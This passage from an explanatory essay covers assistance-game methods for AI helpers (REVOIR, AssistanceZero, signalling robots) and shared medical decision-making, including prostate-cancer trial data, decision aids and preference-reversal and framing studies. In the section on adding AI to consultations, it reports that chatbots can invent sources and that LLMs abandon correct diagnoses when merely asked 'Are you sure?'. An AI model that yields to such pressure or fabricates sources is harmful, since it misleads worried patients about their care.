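*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a program that uses an LLM to make this comparison. The LLM lists several things the user might want, in ordinary language, and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how good its next action would be after each answer. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better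 than the expected result of acting now.

In simulated cooking tasks where users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when users could correct a wrong answer, while the other methods asked more often.

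The users in these tests were LLMs, so the results don't show how well REVOIR would work with a patient who is tired or misunderstands the question. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question can be useful because its answer makes a later question useful. Asking Ruth whether she lives alone may not settle her treatment, but it tells her doctor whether to ask who could look after her at home. A program that judges each question only by its effect on the next action could miss the value of the first question.

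### Why a person might teach

A person who knows that an assistant is learning from her may do something slightly worse now to get better help later. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes many more. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

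Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if she makes two staples, a robot that expects her to act as if she were alone learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

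The best policy is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). At these limits, 51 of each item are worth as much to her as 92 of the one she prefers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people steering a robot around a map with several good areas. In the efficient demonstration, the robot went straight to the best area and stayed there, while in the instructive one it visited the others too. Robots that learned from instructive demonstrations had lower regret.

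Nobody has to program the teaching, since it follows from the shared reward. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also found teaching in the solutions to larger games. Patients may do something similar. Ruth might describe her worst day of pain instead of a typical one to show her doctor how much comfort matters to her. If he thinks that day was typical, he will overestimate how often she is in pain.

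### Why exact solutions are hard

To play the game perfectly, an assistant has to plan for everything it might learn, because each action has a direct result and also affects what the assistant will know later. With two possible goals, the posterior is a single number between 0 and 1, but with 1,000 goals it is a list of 999 numbers, and the assistant needs a plan for every list it could end up with. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Fern and colleagues prove that the hidden-goal version is PSPACE-complete even if every action's effect is predictable, so no known algorithm solves all cases in a reasonable time.

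Treating the person as a player makes planning harder. The usual method uses an imaginary coordinator who tells the person what to do for every θ she might have. With five actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, instructions to choose from at every step. Malik and colleagues avoid this by relying on the person, who already knows θ, to work out her own best action. Their method still finds the optimal solution and also works for people who don't act rationally, but planning is still hard.

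Short-sighted policies can do well in simple cases. In a restricted version of their model, Fern and colleagues let the assistant offer help before each of the person's actions and earn a bonus of 1 whenever the help fits. They prove that choosing the help that looks best for the next step loses, on average, no more than the entropy of the goals. For 1,000 equally likely goals, that limit is about ten bonuses. The proof assumes that the person is competent alone, accepts any useful help and loses nothing from useless help. These assumptions suit an assistant that suggests folders on a computer, one of the uses they tested, but not medicine, where the wrong help can do harm.

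*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) points out that earlier analyses also assumed both players see the full state of the world. Doctors and patients rarely do, since neither can directly see how far a disease has spread.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Early experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house, and an assistant tries to help build the house without seeing the plan. Each block correctly placed or removed adds 1 to the score, and each mistake subtracts 1.

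A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place very few, and even the best version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. Its neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant might take
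- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- a probability for each type of block at every position in the finished house
- a prediction of what the person will do next

The program uses these outputs to search through possible continuations, much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches through moves. The results then become training data for the network.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two trained by imitation. They trained the first on 10,000 simulated building sessions with the plan hidden, so that it learned to predict a builder's next action, as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's. They then fine-tuned it to copy an expert human assistant, which resembles an early stage of chatbot training. This table shows how each did with a simulated person:

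| Assistant | Share of house the assistant built | Blocks the person placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to predict the builder | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also trained to copy an expert | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants: the expert-copying assistant, AssistanceZero and a human expert. They rated the assistants' helpfulness at 1.7, 3.1 and 4.0 out of 5, respectively. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other misplaced blocks.

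The comparison may make AssistanceZero look better than it is, because the recordings of the expert came from only nine building sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage of chatbot training, because people find it hard to rate single moves such as a step to the left. Even so, the study shows that an assistant can help real people while it is still very uncertain about their goal. It doesn't test asking questions, since the assistant could only watch, place blocks and break them. The builders also had a finished plan in front of them, which few patients have, and a misplaced block is easy to remove.

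### Guarantees and their conditions

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of coming close to the best possible result. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give one for a simpler game with many rounds. In each round the person sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. Both then receive the same reward. If both follow the paper's algorithms for T rounds, then

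(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best pair of fixed policies) − (their total reward)

grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the pair get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward. If they agree beforehand on a code that links the person's actions to policies for the assistant, the shortfall grows only like the square root of T. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

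The person has to follow a learning algorithm too, which few patients would do. Rounds don't affect each other, so an early treatment can't rule out a later one. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what happens in the game, so the guarantee doesn't cover a patient who changes her mind after trying a treatment. The paper proves that there are basic limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences do change in response to the game.

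Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which a single action can reveal the goal. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Goal X requires both new blocks at the side, while goal Y requires one at the side and one on top. The person wants X, but the robot initially gives it a 25% probability.

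She puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she acts as if alone reasons that someone who wants X would always do this, and someone who wants Y would do it half the time. Its belief in X rises to

0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%

The robot still rates Y as more likely, so it puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If she had put hers on top instead, the robot would have been certain of Y. Whenever the robot initially assigns Y a probability above two-thirds, she can't stop it from building the wrong shape.

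Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes instead that she has thought about how it will respond. If she wanted Y, she would put her block on top, because that would leave no doubt. So when she puts it at the side, the robot becomes certain that she wants X and completes the right shape. They prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution if every goal has its own signalling action, signalling has no downside for the person, and both players are close to perfectly rational. The simulations involve no human participants. In a clinic, the clearest signal often has a downside for the patient. For example, refusing a drug may show how strongly she feels about its side effects, but she then goes without the drug.

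### When the model of the person is wrong

The robot that recognises X so well would fail with someone who wants Y and doesn't know about the signal. Working alone, she could start with either block, and if she happens to start at the side, the robot becomes certain that she wants X. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this kind of concern, but reply that their robot at least gives people more control over what it does. That is true for people who learn what each action signals.

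A question can mislead an assistant in the same way. Suppose the assistant that is 60% sure of A asks, "Would you like A?" The person says yes to any suggestion, but the assistant takes every answer as truthful. It becomes certain of A, so it acts and has no reason to ask again. It is still right only 60% of the time, so the result is worth 2 − 1 = 1, less than if it had acted without asking. A doctor whose patients tend to agree with him faces the same risk.

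To measure how much the model of the person matters, Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different simulated people and tested each assistant with all of them. The simulated people who pursued the goal almost perfectly built much faster than real players and were poor predictors of what real players did. Assistants trained with these simulated people did worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly found that regret in their map simulations was lowest when the robot expected people to be fairly rational but not perfect.

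### Doubt about whether there is a utility function

An assistance game lets the assistant be uncertain about θ, but it assumes that the person has a utility function. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, questions this assumption, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, can't be measured on a common scale. A utility function puts all outcomes in a single order, so if Berlin is right, the function that the assistant is trying to learn doesn't exist, and more data won't help find it.

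Ruth may be unable to choose between a treatment that gives her six more months and one that preserves her speech. If she valued them equally, adding one week to the first treatment should make her choose it. If she still can't decide, the two options may not be comparable for her. An assistant that assumes she has a utility function will attribute her hesitation to noise or a very small difference in value, and may become confident in an exchange rate between months and speech that she has never had.

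The game also assumes that the person knows θ from the start. Researchers have relaxed this assumption in simple settings. The blog post *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* reviews a result that if a person is still learning her own preferences, an assistant needs to model how she learns them. Its author worries that the setting may have been too simple to be interesting. The model still assumes that there are preferences to discover.

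The best reply is that θ doesn't have to be a ranking of outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues allow it to be any information that describes the shared goal, and REVOIR represents it in ordinary language. A designer could therefore include the possibility that Ruth has no settled ranking and wants to choose for herself. Under that hypothesis, the assistant would get a high reward for explaining the options and leaving the decision to her, and a low one for deciding for her.

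Spizzirri's answer to a related proposal also applies here. Rules for handling conflicts between values are themselves values, so someone has to choose them, and people disagree about those too. In Ruth's case, the designer has to weigh leaving the choice to her against a longer life. Spizzirri also objects that deferring to a human on every decision isn't practical at scale. This objection is weaker in a clinic, where a patient faces only a few major decisions and would usually expect to make them. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed description of values is often good enough for limited tools that people monitor, and reserves the strongest warnings for highly capable, autonomous systems.

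Assuming that a person has a utility function is therefore less dangerous in a tool that supports a consultation than in a machine acting alone, provided the tool can recognise when the person has no clear preference. But if the tool then hands the choice back to Ruth, it has not helped her decide.

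## Working out values in conversation

Ruth may hesitate because she has never had to choose between her speech and six more months of life. People learn which foods or jobs suit them by trying several, but most patients face a serious illness without that practice. Supporters of shared decision-making therefore expect many preferences to form during the consultation. The doctor has to help Ruth reach an answer, which takes different skills from finding out one she already has.

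### From paternalism to partnership

Charles, Whelan and Gafni (1999), in *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?*, describe paternalism as the dominant approach to treatment decisions for many decades. An American presidential commission wrote about shared decision-making in 1982, but the idea remained vague. Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997), in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, proposed four key characteristics:

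- At least two people take part, the physician and the patient.
- Both share information.
- Both take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment.
- They agree on the treatment to carry out.

A doctor who explains the options and then leaves the patient to choose alone does not meet the third condition, and neither does an analyst who collects a patient's utilities and reports the best option. The three researchers had in mind life-threatening illnesses with several treatments and much uncertainty. Their revised framework, *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999), separates the steps of a decision and allows the approach to change along the way. A patient might start by wanting the doctor to decide and later take a larger part.

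*Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) gives doctors a practical guide to talking with patients in three steps: "choice talk", "option talk" and "decision talk". In this model, patients move from initial preferences to informed ones by thinking through what each option would mean for them. *A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) replaced "choice talk" with "team talk" because critics thought the earlier version neglected patients' goals and their need for support.

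Of 316 doctors who reviewed the new version, 67% found it easy to understand and 59% thought it could help in practice. These opinions about a teaching tool don't show that patients decide better when doctors use it. Patients also had little say in the design. Only seven of the 153 people who completed an earlier survey about it described themselves as patients.

### A consultation about prostate cancer

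Suppose Daniel, who is 62, has a small cancer confined to his prostate. He could have surgery or radiotherapy now, or have regular check-ups and get treatment if the cancer progresses.

In team talk, Daniel's doctor tells him that there is a choice and that she will help him make it. Her offer of help matters because some patients are unsettled by being offered options and fear that the doctor is abandoning them. She also asks about his goals. He coaches a swimming team and wants to continue, but his first reaction is that he wants the cancer out.

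In option talk, she compares the options. The best evidence comes from a British trial called ProtecT, which randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) report the men's outcomes after a median of 15 years. Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues report the men's own accounts of their symptoms in *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*.

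| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Wore pads for leaking urine, years 7 to 12 | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Had erections firm enough for intercourse, year 7 | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Got up at least twice a night to urinate, year 12 | 47% | 34% | 48% |
| Leaked faeces, year 12 | 6% | 6% | 12% |

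The differences in deaths from prostate cancer are small enough to be due to chance. Of the 356 men who died of any cause, only 45 died of prostate cancer. The doctor tells Daniel that the cancer spread in about 9 of every 100 men who started with monitoring and 5 of every 100 who had surgery. She could also say that surgery halves the risk of spread, which is true but might affect him differently.

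She also has to explain what monitoring involves. By the end of the study, 61% of the men assigned to it had received surgery or radiotherapy, and 24% were alive without any treatment for the cancer. The side effects in the monitoring column therefore include those of later treatment. Techniques have changed since the men entered the trial between 2001 and 2009, but Donovan and colleagues note that studies of newer treatments found similar side effects over the first three to five years.

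In decision talk, the doctor asks Daniel what matters most to him. He says he wanted the operation because he assumed he would die without it. Now he worries that leaking urine at the swimming pool would be humiliating. He also wonders whether he could bear waiting for test results every few months. She asks him to imagine a year with each option, and suggests that he talk to his wife and come back in two weeks. Elwyn and colleagues recommend allowing time for such conversations because patients often work out what they think with family and friends.

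When he returns, Daniel chooses monitoring, and they agree on what would make them reconsider. In ProtecT, doctors reviewed the plan if a man's blood level of the protein PSA rose by at least 50% within a year, or if he or his doctor was worried. Another man could hear the same figures and choose surgery because, with monitoring, he would think about the cancer every day.

Daniel changed his mind for two reasons. The doctor corrected a false belief about his chances, which any good source of information could have done. Daniel also considered the pool for the first time. He may always have cared more about coaching than about a few percentage points of risk, or he may have formed that preference as he talked.

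### What a decision aid contains

Doctors can support such conversations with a patient decision aid, which may be a leaflet, a video or a website. According to *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Cochrane, 2024), a review of medical evidence, an aid must at least make clear that there is a decision to make, give evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and help people clarify their values.

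*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes implicit from explicit methods of helping people clarify their values. An implicit method describes the options vividly enough for people to imagine living with them, or encourages people to think about what matters to them. An explicit method gives people something to do, such as listing pros and cons, ranking outcomes or dividing a budget of points among them. In "social matching", people watch characters make the decision and pick the one they identify with. Standard gambles and time trade-offs can also be used to clarify values.

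Swing weighting is one of the more mathematical methods. Daniel's doctor shows him three improvements, using the trial's figures for monitoring and surgery:

- The chance that the cancer spreads falls from 9% to 5%.
- The chance of needing pads falls from 24% to 11%.
- The chance of firm erections after seven years rises from 18% to 30%.

He gives 100 points to the improvement he wants most, in leakage, and scores the others in comparison, giving 80 to the reduced chance of spread and 20 to the improvement in erections. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Monitoring is better for leakage and erections, so it scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, while surgery scores 0.4. A man who gave 100 points to spread, 60 to leakage and 20 to erections would get 0.56 for surgery and 0.44 for monitoring. Each man sees the size of every change before he scores it, as any question about weights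 requires.

A decision analyst would recommend the option with the higher score, whereas in value clarification the score is a starting point for more discussion. If Daniel still wants surgery even though monitoring scores higher, the three outcomes may have left out his dread of living with cancer, or he may not yet have taken in the figures.

The choice of outcomes can also distort the result. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, by van Til, Peay and colleagues, recommends outcomes that are relevant, do not overlap and do not unfairly favor any option. If the exercise listed pads, wet clothes and embarrassment separately, Daniel might count leakage three times.

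### Do the exercises help?

Witteman and colleagues combined randomised trials of 43 value clarification methods. The share of people whose choices conflicted with their values was four percentage points lower with explicit methods than with implicit methods or control conditions. Explicit methods also slightly reduced decisional conflict, which is how unsure or uncomfortable people feel about a decision. Methods that calculate how well each option fits a person's answers led to more choices in line with people's values than other methods did.

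The review by van Til and colleagues, published in August 2026, reaches more cautious conclusions. It covers 50 studies of exercises that measure preferences numerically. The most common method, used in 16 studies, was adaptive conjoint analysis, in which a program uses a person's ratings to choose which hypothetical treatments to show next. People generally liked the exercises, which took from under three minutes to more than half an hour, though some found them complicated. But only 10 of the studies involved patients facing the decision at the time. Of the seven studies that measured decisional conflict and compared an exercise with a control, only three found less conflict with the exercise than with an implicit method or educational material. Van Til and colleagues could not say which exercise works best, or whether showing people their results makes their choices fit their preferences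 better.

The two reviews differ partly because Witteman and colleagues included only randomised trials and pooled their results, while van Til and colleagues included many small development studies too varied to pool. Results can be mixed even within a single study. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) report that an adaptive conjoint exercise brought choices closer to people's values but did not make people feel clearer about those values or less conflicted.

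Better agreement could also result from suggestion. If a program tells Daniel that monitoring is his "best match", he may choose it for that reason, even if he assigned the points carelessly. In one trial that van Til and colleagues describe, people's choices matched the exercise's prediction more often when the exercise showed them which options fitted their ratings. The exercise may have helped them see what their values implied, or they may have just followed its advice.

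### The Cochrane review

The evidence for decision aids as a whole is much larger. The Cochrane review includes 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 different decisions. Its main comparisons with usual care were:

| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Informed choices that match values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
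| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Feeling unclear about values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret, out of 100 | No clear difference | 22 |

The reviewers rate the first result as moderate-certainty evidence and the others as high-certainty. The gains in knowledge are hard to dispute, since they appear in over a hundred trials. The result about values comes from about a tenth of the trials, and its meaning depends on how researchers measured it.

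*Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* examined the 86 trials in an earlier version of the review and found that 13 reported whether choices agreed with values. Six of the 13 used the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, a questionnaire under which a choice is informed if the person knows enough about the options and acts in line with their attitude. Reder and Kolip (2017) used the same criteria in *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* A woman makes an informed choice if she has adequate knowledge and either favours screening and attends, or opposes it and stays away.

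On such a measure, an aid can succeed by teaching facts alone. Suppose 80 of every 100 people act in line with their attitudes, with or without an aid. If 40 of those 80 know enough without the aid and 70 know enough with it, informed choices become 1.75 times as common. That equals the Cochrane result, even though nobody's choice fits their attitude any better. There is no evidence that the real increase came about this way, but the pooled figure can't rule it out.

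A deeper problem with using people's stated values as the standard is that the decision aid may have shaped those values. Suppose one aid opens with a film about a man coping with incontinence, and another opens with a film about a man whose cancer has spread. People who watch the first might rate avoiding leakage as most important and choose monitoring, while those who watch the second might rate preventing spread as most important and choose surgery. Both groups' choices would match their stated values. A trial that asks about values only after people have used an aid can't show whether the aid uncovered those values or shaped them.

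Researchers could learn more by asking people about their values before and after they use a decision aid, and again some months later. They could also compare two aids that give the same facts in a different order. If the aids led similar people to different values, at least one must have influenced them. Few studies have done anything similar. In van Til and colleagues' review, only two of 11 studies that compared people's choices with their stated preferences recorded the intended choice both before and after the preference exercise. An evidence table from the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario lists the match between values and choices as an outcome measured soon after people used the aid.

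Longer-term results would help, but they are also scarce. Cochrane's *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* notes that no trial measured health outcomes linked to people's preferences, such as whether men who most wanted to avoid leakage did avoid it. It also finds too little evidence on whether people stick to the option they choose. The trials found no difference in regret, which is reassuring about harm, but one might expect less regret if aids led to choices that suited people much better.

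### Adding AI to the consultation

Most research on AI in shared decision-making has not measured the quality of decisions. Di Palma and colleagues found that only a minority of their sources assessed the decision process directly, while many looked at accuracy, workload or whether people liked a tool. They cite a review of 39 publications that were too different to combine into an overall effect.

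Di Palma and colleagues describe a randomised trial of two programs that listen to consultations and draft the notes, with 238 outpatient physicians. One program reduced the time doctors spent on notes, but the other had no statistically significant effect, and the notes sometimes contained clinically important errors. They point out that saving time improves the relationship with patients only if doctors use it to listen, explain or follow up.

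Patients can also use a chatbot to rehearse the conversation, understand a biopsy report, or prepare questions. But the chatbot can invent sources or present an average risk as a confident prediction for one person. In a test of ten LLMs on medical cases, asking "Are you sure?" without adding any information made their diagnoses less accurate overall. A worried patient who keeps doubting a correct answer could therefore get a wrong one.

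### Time, power and unwilling patients

Doctors often object that they have no time for this process. In the Cochrane review, using an aid during the visit added 1.5 minutes on average, and using one beforehand made no clear difference, though only five trials with 420 people tested that. These figures suggest that decision aids take little extra time, but they don't cover the whole process. Elwyn and colleagues accept that some patients will need more than one visit, and Daniel needed two. Suitable aids can also be hard to find. Paudel, Bommineni and Ippolito (2026), in *Shared Decision Making, Decision Aids and Patient Reported Outcome Measures*, looked for aids for people with an overactive bladder and found that none of the peer-reviewed ones were publicly available.

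Unequal power is a harder problem. The doctor knows more, controls the appointment and decides which options to mention, while the patient may be frightened or have trouble with numbers. *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* analysed meetings in which specialists discussed cancer cases with the patient present. Option talk made up 78% of what people said, decision talk 17% and team talk 5%. The specialists said the final decision was the patient's, but they didn't explicitly invite patients to join the conversation.

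Patients may also adopt a doctor's priorities without realising it. Paudel and colleagues found that people with an overactive bladder rely heavily on their doctor's recommendation, although doctors and patients often rank safety and effectiveness differently. In one survey of 200 patients, 87% said they were involved in treatment decisions, but fewer than half had taken part in decisions to change, continue or stop a treatment.

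Supporters reply that unequal power is the reason to share decisions deliberately, and that team talk exists to invite the patient to take part. They have some support from the Cochrane finding that fewer people left the decision to the clinician after using an aid. But an aid can't make a doctor listen, and Elwyn and colleagues consider clinicians' attitudes a harder barrier than time.

Some patients would rather have the doctor decide. Elwyn and colleagues argue that wanting information is different from wanting full responsibility, and that a shared decision can leave most of the responsibility with the doctor if the patient prefers. Some people also decline at first because the offer surprises them, so it makes sense to ask again once they understand the options. Pressing them further would override the wishes the doctor is supposed to respect. If Daniel still wants his doctor to choose,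 she can, but she needs to know about the swimming team first.

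## Whether people have settled preferences to find

Decision analysts and supporters of shared decision-making disagree about what happens when a patient answers a question about her values. If Ruth already gives survival a stable weight, her doctor's questions measure it, and any sound set of questions should lead to the same treatment. If her answer depends on how he asks, his question helps produce the preference he then acts on, so he needs a reason to ask one way rather than another. Psychologists call such a preference constructed.

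### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence that answers depend on the question comes from an experiment with imaginary bets. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 male students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

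If one utility function determined both choices and prices, the students would have put the higher price on the bet they chose. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of the 173 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose. Their preferences were as strong for the choices they reversed as for the others, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

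Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down too little. People choosing directly between two bets have no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The ratio of the two prizes correlated 0.55 with how many students priced the riskier bet higher, but −0.03 with how many chose the safer one. The difference between the possible losses correlated 0.82 with choices but had no such correlation with prices.

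The reversals persisted when people played for real money. In a third experiment, 14 students answered every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets. Six reversed every time they could, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same behaviour among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

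Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview in which one student repeated the inconsistency. He chose bet B over bet A three times, yet he priced A at 500, 650 and 550 points and B at 400 each time. An experimenter who owned both bets could exploit this by selling him A for 550 points, letting him swap it for B, which he prefers, and buying B back for 400. He would lose 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter could then repeat the trades.

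Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed their preferences and urged them to resolve the conflict. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed only after hearing how someone could take their points. The other two refused, insisting that both answers reflected their true feelings.

### Could it be random error?

People often answer the same question differently on different days, even when their preferences are stable. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 experiment in which researchers offered people gambles with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize that varied. They repeated each offer up to 14 times over several weeks. One participant never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents, always accepted when it was 16,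 and accepted more often as the prize rose between those amounts. Someone with a fixed preference and some random error would behave this way, and the pattern resembles the exponential formula used in inverse reinforcement learning.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether such errors could produce their reversals. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet, r the probability of an error in choosing, and s the probability of an error that puts the prices in the wrong order. Then

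P(chooses safer, prices riskier higher) = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

P(chooses riskier, prices safer higher) = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

Fitting the model to the first experiment requires p(1 − p) to be 0.295, which is impossible because the product can't exceed 0.25. The nearest possible value of p is one half, where the two formulas are equal, so both kinds of reversal should be equally common. But the first kind made up 42.5% of responses and the second 3.1%. With real money, the figures were 32.1% and 4.8%.

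Random error could still be lopsided in a way this model leaves out. Someone unsure what the bets are worth can't sensibly price the safer one above $4, but could price the riskier one at anything up to $16. Uncertainty would then raise the riskier bet's price more than the safer bet's. Loomes and Pogrebna dealt with this by inferring the value of each bet from repeated choices between the bet and a sure sum. On this measure the reversals largely disappeared, and the few that remained were small. When the same people named prices directly, the strong pattern returned.

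Most people's repeated choices fitted a consistent ranking once the researchers allowed for variation, which is some of the best evidence for stable preferences. Their prices were regular too, so each method measured something stable, but the two methods disagreed. In the heart-transplant survey, the fitted weights predicted three quarters of the participants' later answers, but those were comparisons of the same type, so they don't show what another method would have found.

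One reason to trust choices more than prices for treatment decisions is that the patient will eventually have to choose. A standard gamble already relies on choices when an interviewer runs it in steps.

### Survival rates and death rates

Wording can change a choice even when the method stays the same. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Some of them saw these survival figures:

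| Out of 100 patients | Alive after treatment | Alive after one year | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiotherapy | 100 | 77 | 22 |

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes a study in which people chose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. Some respondents saw survival rates, and others saw the same figures as deaths. Out of 100 patients who had surgery, 10 died during or soon after treatment, 32 had died by the end of one year and 66 by the end of five years. The figures for radiotherapy were 0, 23 and 78. Among respondents who saw survival rates, 18% chose radiotherapy, compared with 44% of those who saw death rates. Experienced physicians were no less affected than patients. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger gain than raising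 the chance of survival from 90% to 100%.

When the same facts lead to different choices, it is hard to say which choice expresses what a patient wants, though the patient may have misread the facts. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students and found an even larger effect. Of the students who saw survival rates, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% of those who saw death rates. Some students in the second group complained about the arithmetic because they had added 10, 32 and 66 and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. They had not realised that each figure included the ones before it.

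Macchi and Zulato then rewrote the death rates so that they added up: 10 patients die during treatment, 22 more within a year and 34 more within five years. They also made clear that each group of survivors was part of the one before. Among 90 students who saw the new wording, 73.3% chose surgery with survival rates and 71.1% with death rates, so the framing effect had almost vanished. In a third study, 430 people saw only death rates. Of those given the original format, 17.0% chose surgery and 51.8% said the numbers were wrong. Of those given the rewritten figures, 68.5% chose surgery and 11.4% thought the numbers were wrong.

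Under both wordings, many of these people apparently wanted the best chance of being alive in five years. Of those who chose radiotherapy in the original format, 45.3% gave its long-term results as their reason, although those are worse than the alternative's. Misreading may explain less of the 1982 result. The gap between the two wordings was 26 percentage points in Tversky and Kahneman's figures and 61 in the Italian replication, so the earlier respondents may have understood the numbers better and still reacted to the wording.

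Some critics also argue that answering the two wordings differently need not be a mistake. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* rejects the general rule that logically equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. A surgeon's wording can carry information. If she says that 90 of 100 patients survive, the patient may reasonably take it as encouragement. He is then responding to what he thinks she would advise, and his own values may be stable.

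### Five methods for one imaginary illness

A doctor choosing how to ask patients about their preferences would like to know whether different methods give the same answer and whether patients can tolerate them. Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025), in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, used five methods with the same people in an online survey in Germany. Participants imagined having a progressive disease that would limit their movement and lead to an early death if untreated. They considered three treatments that differed in effectiveness, side effects and how patients take them.

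Two of the methods were the standard gamble and the time trade-off. In direct weighting, participants divided 100 points among the three attributes. In best-worst scaling, they picked the most and least important item from a small set. PAPRIKA asks for pairwise comparisons between treatments that differ on exactly two attributes, such as a more effective drug given by monthly infusion and a less effective one taken as a daily pill. Participants rated their agreement with statements about each method from 1 to 5:

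| Method | I could express my preference | It is too complex | I am satisfied with it | I hope my doctor will use it |
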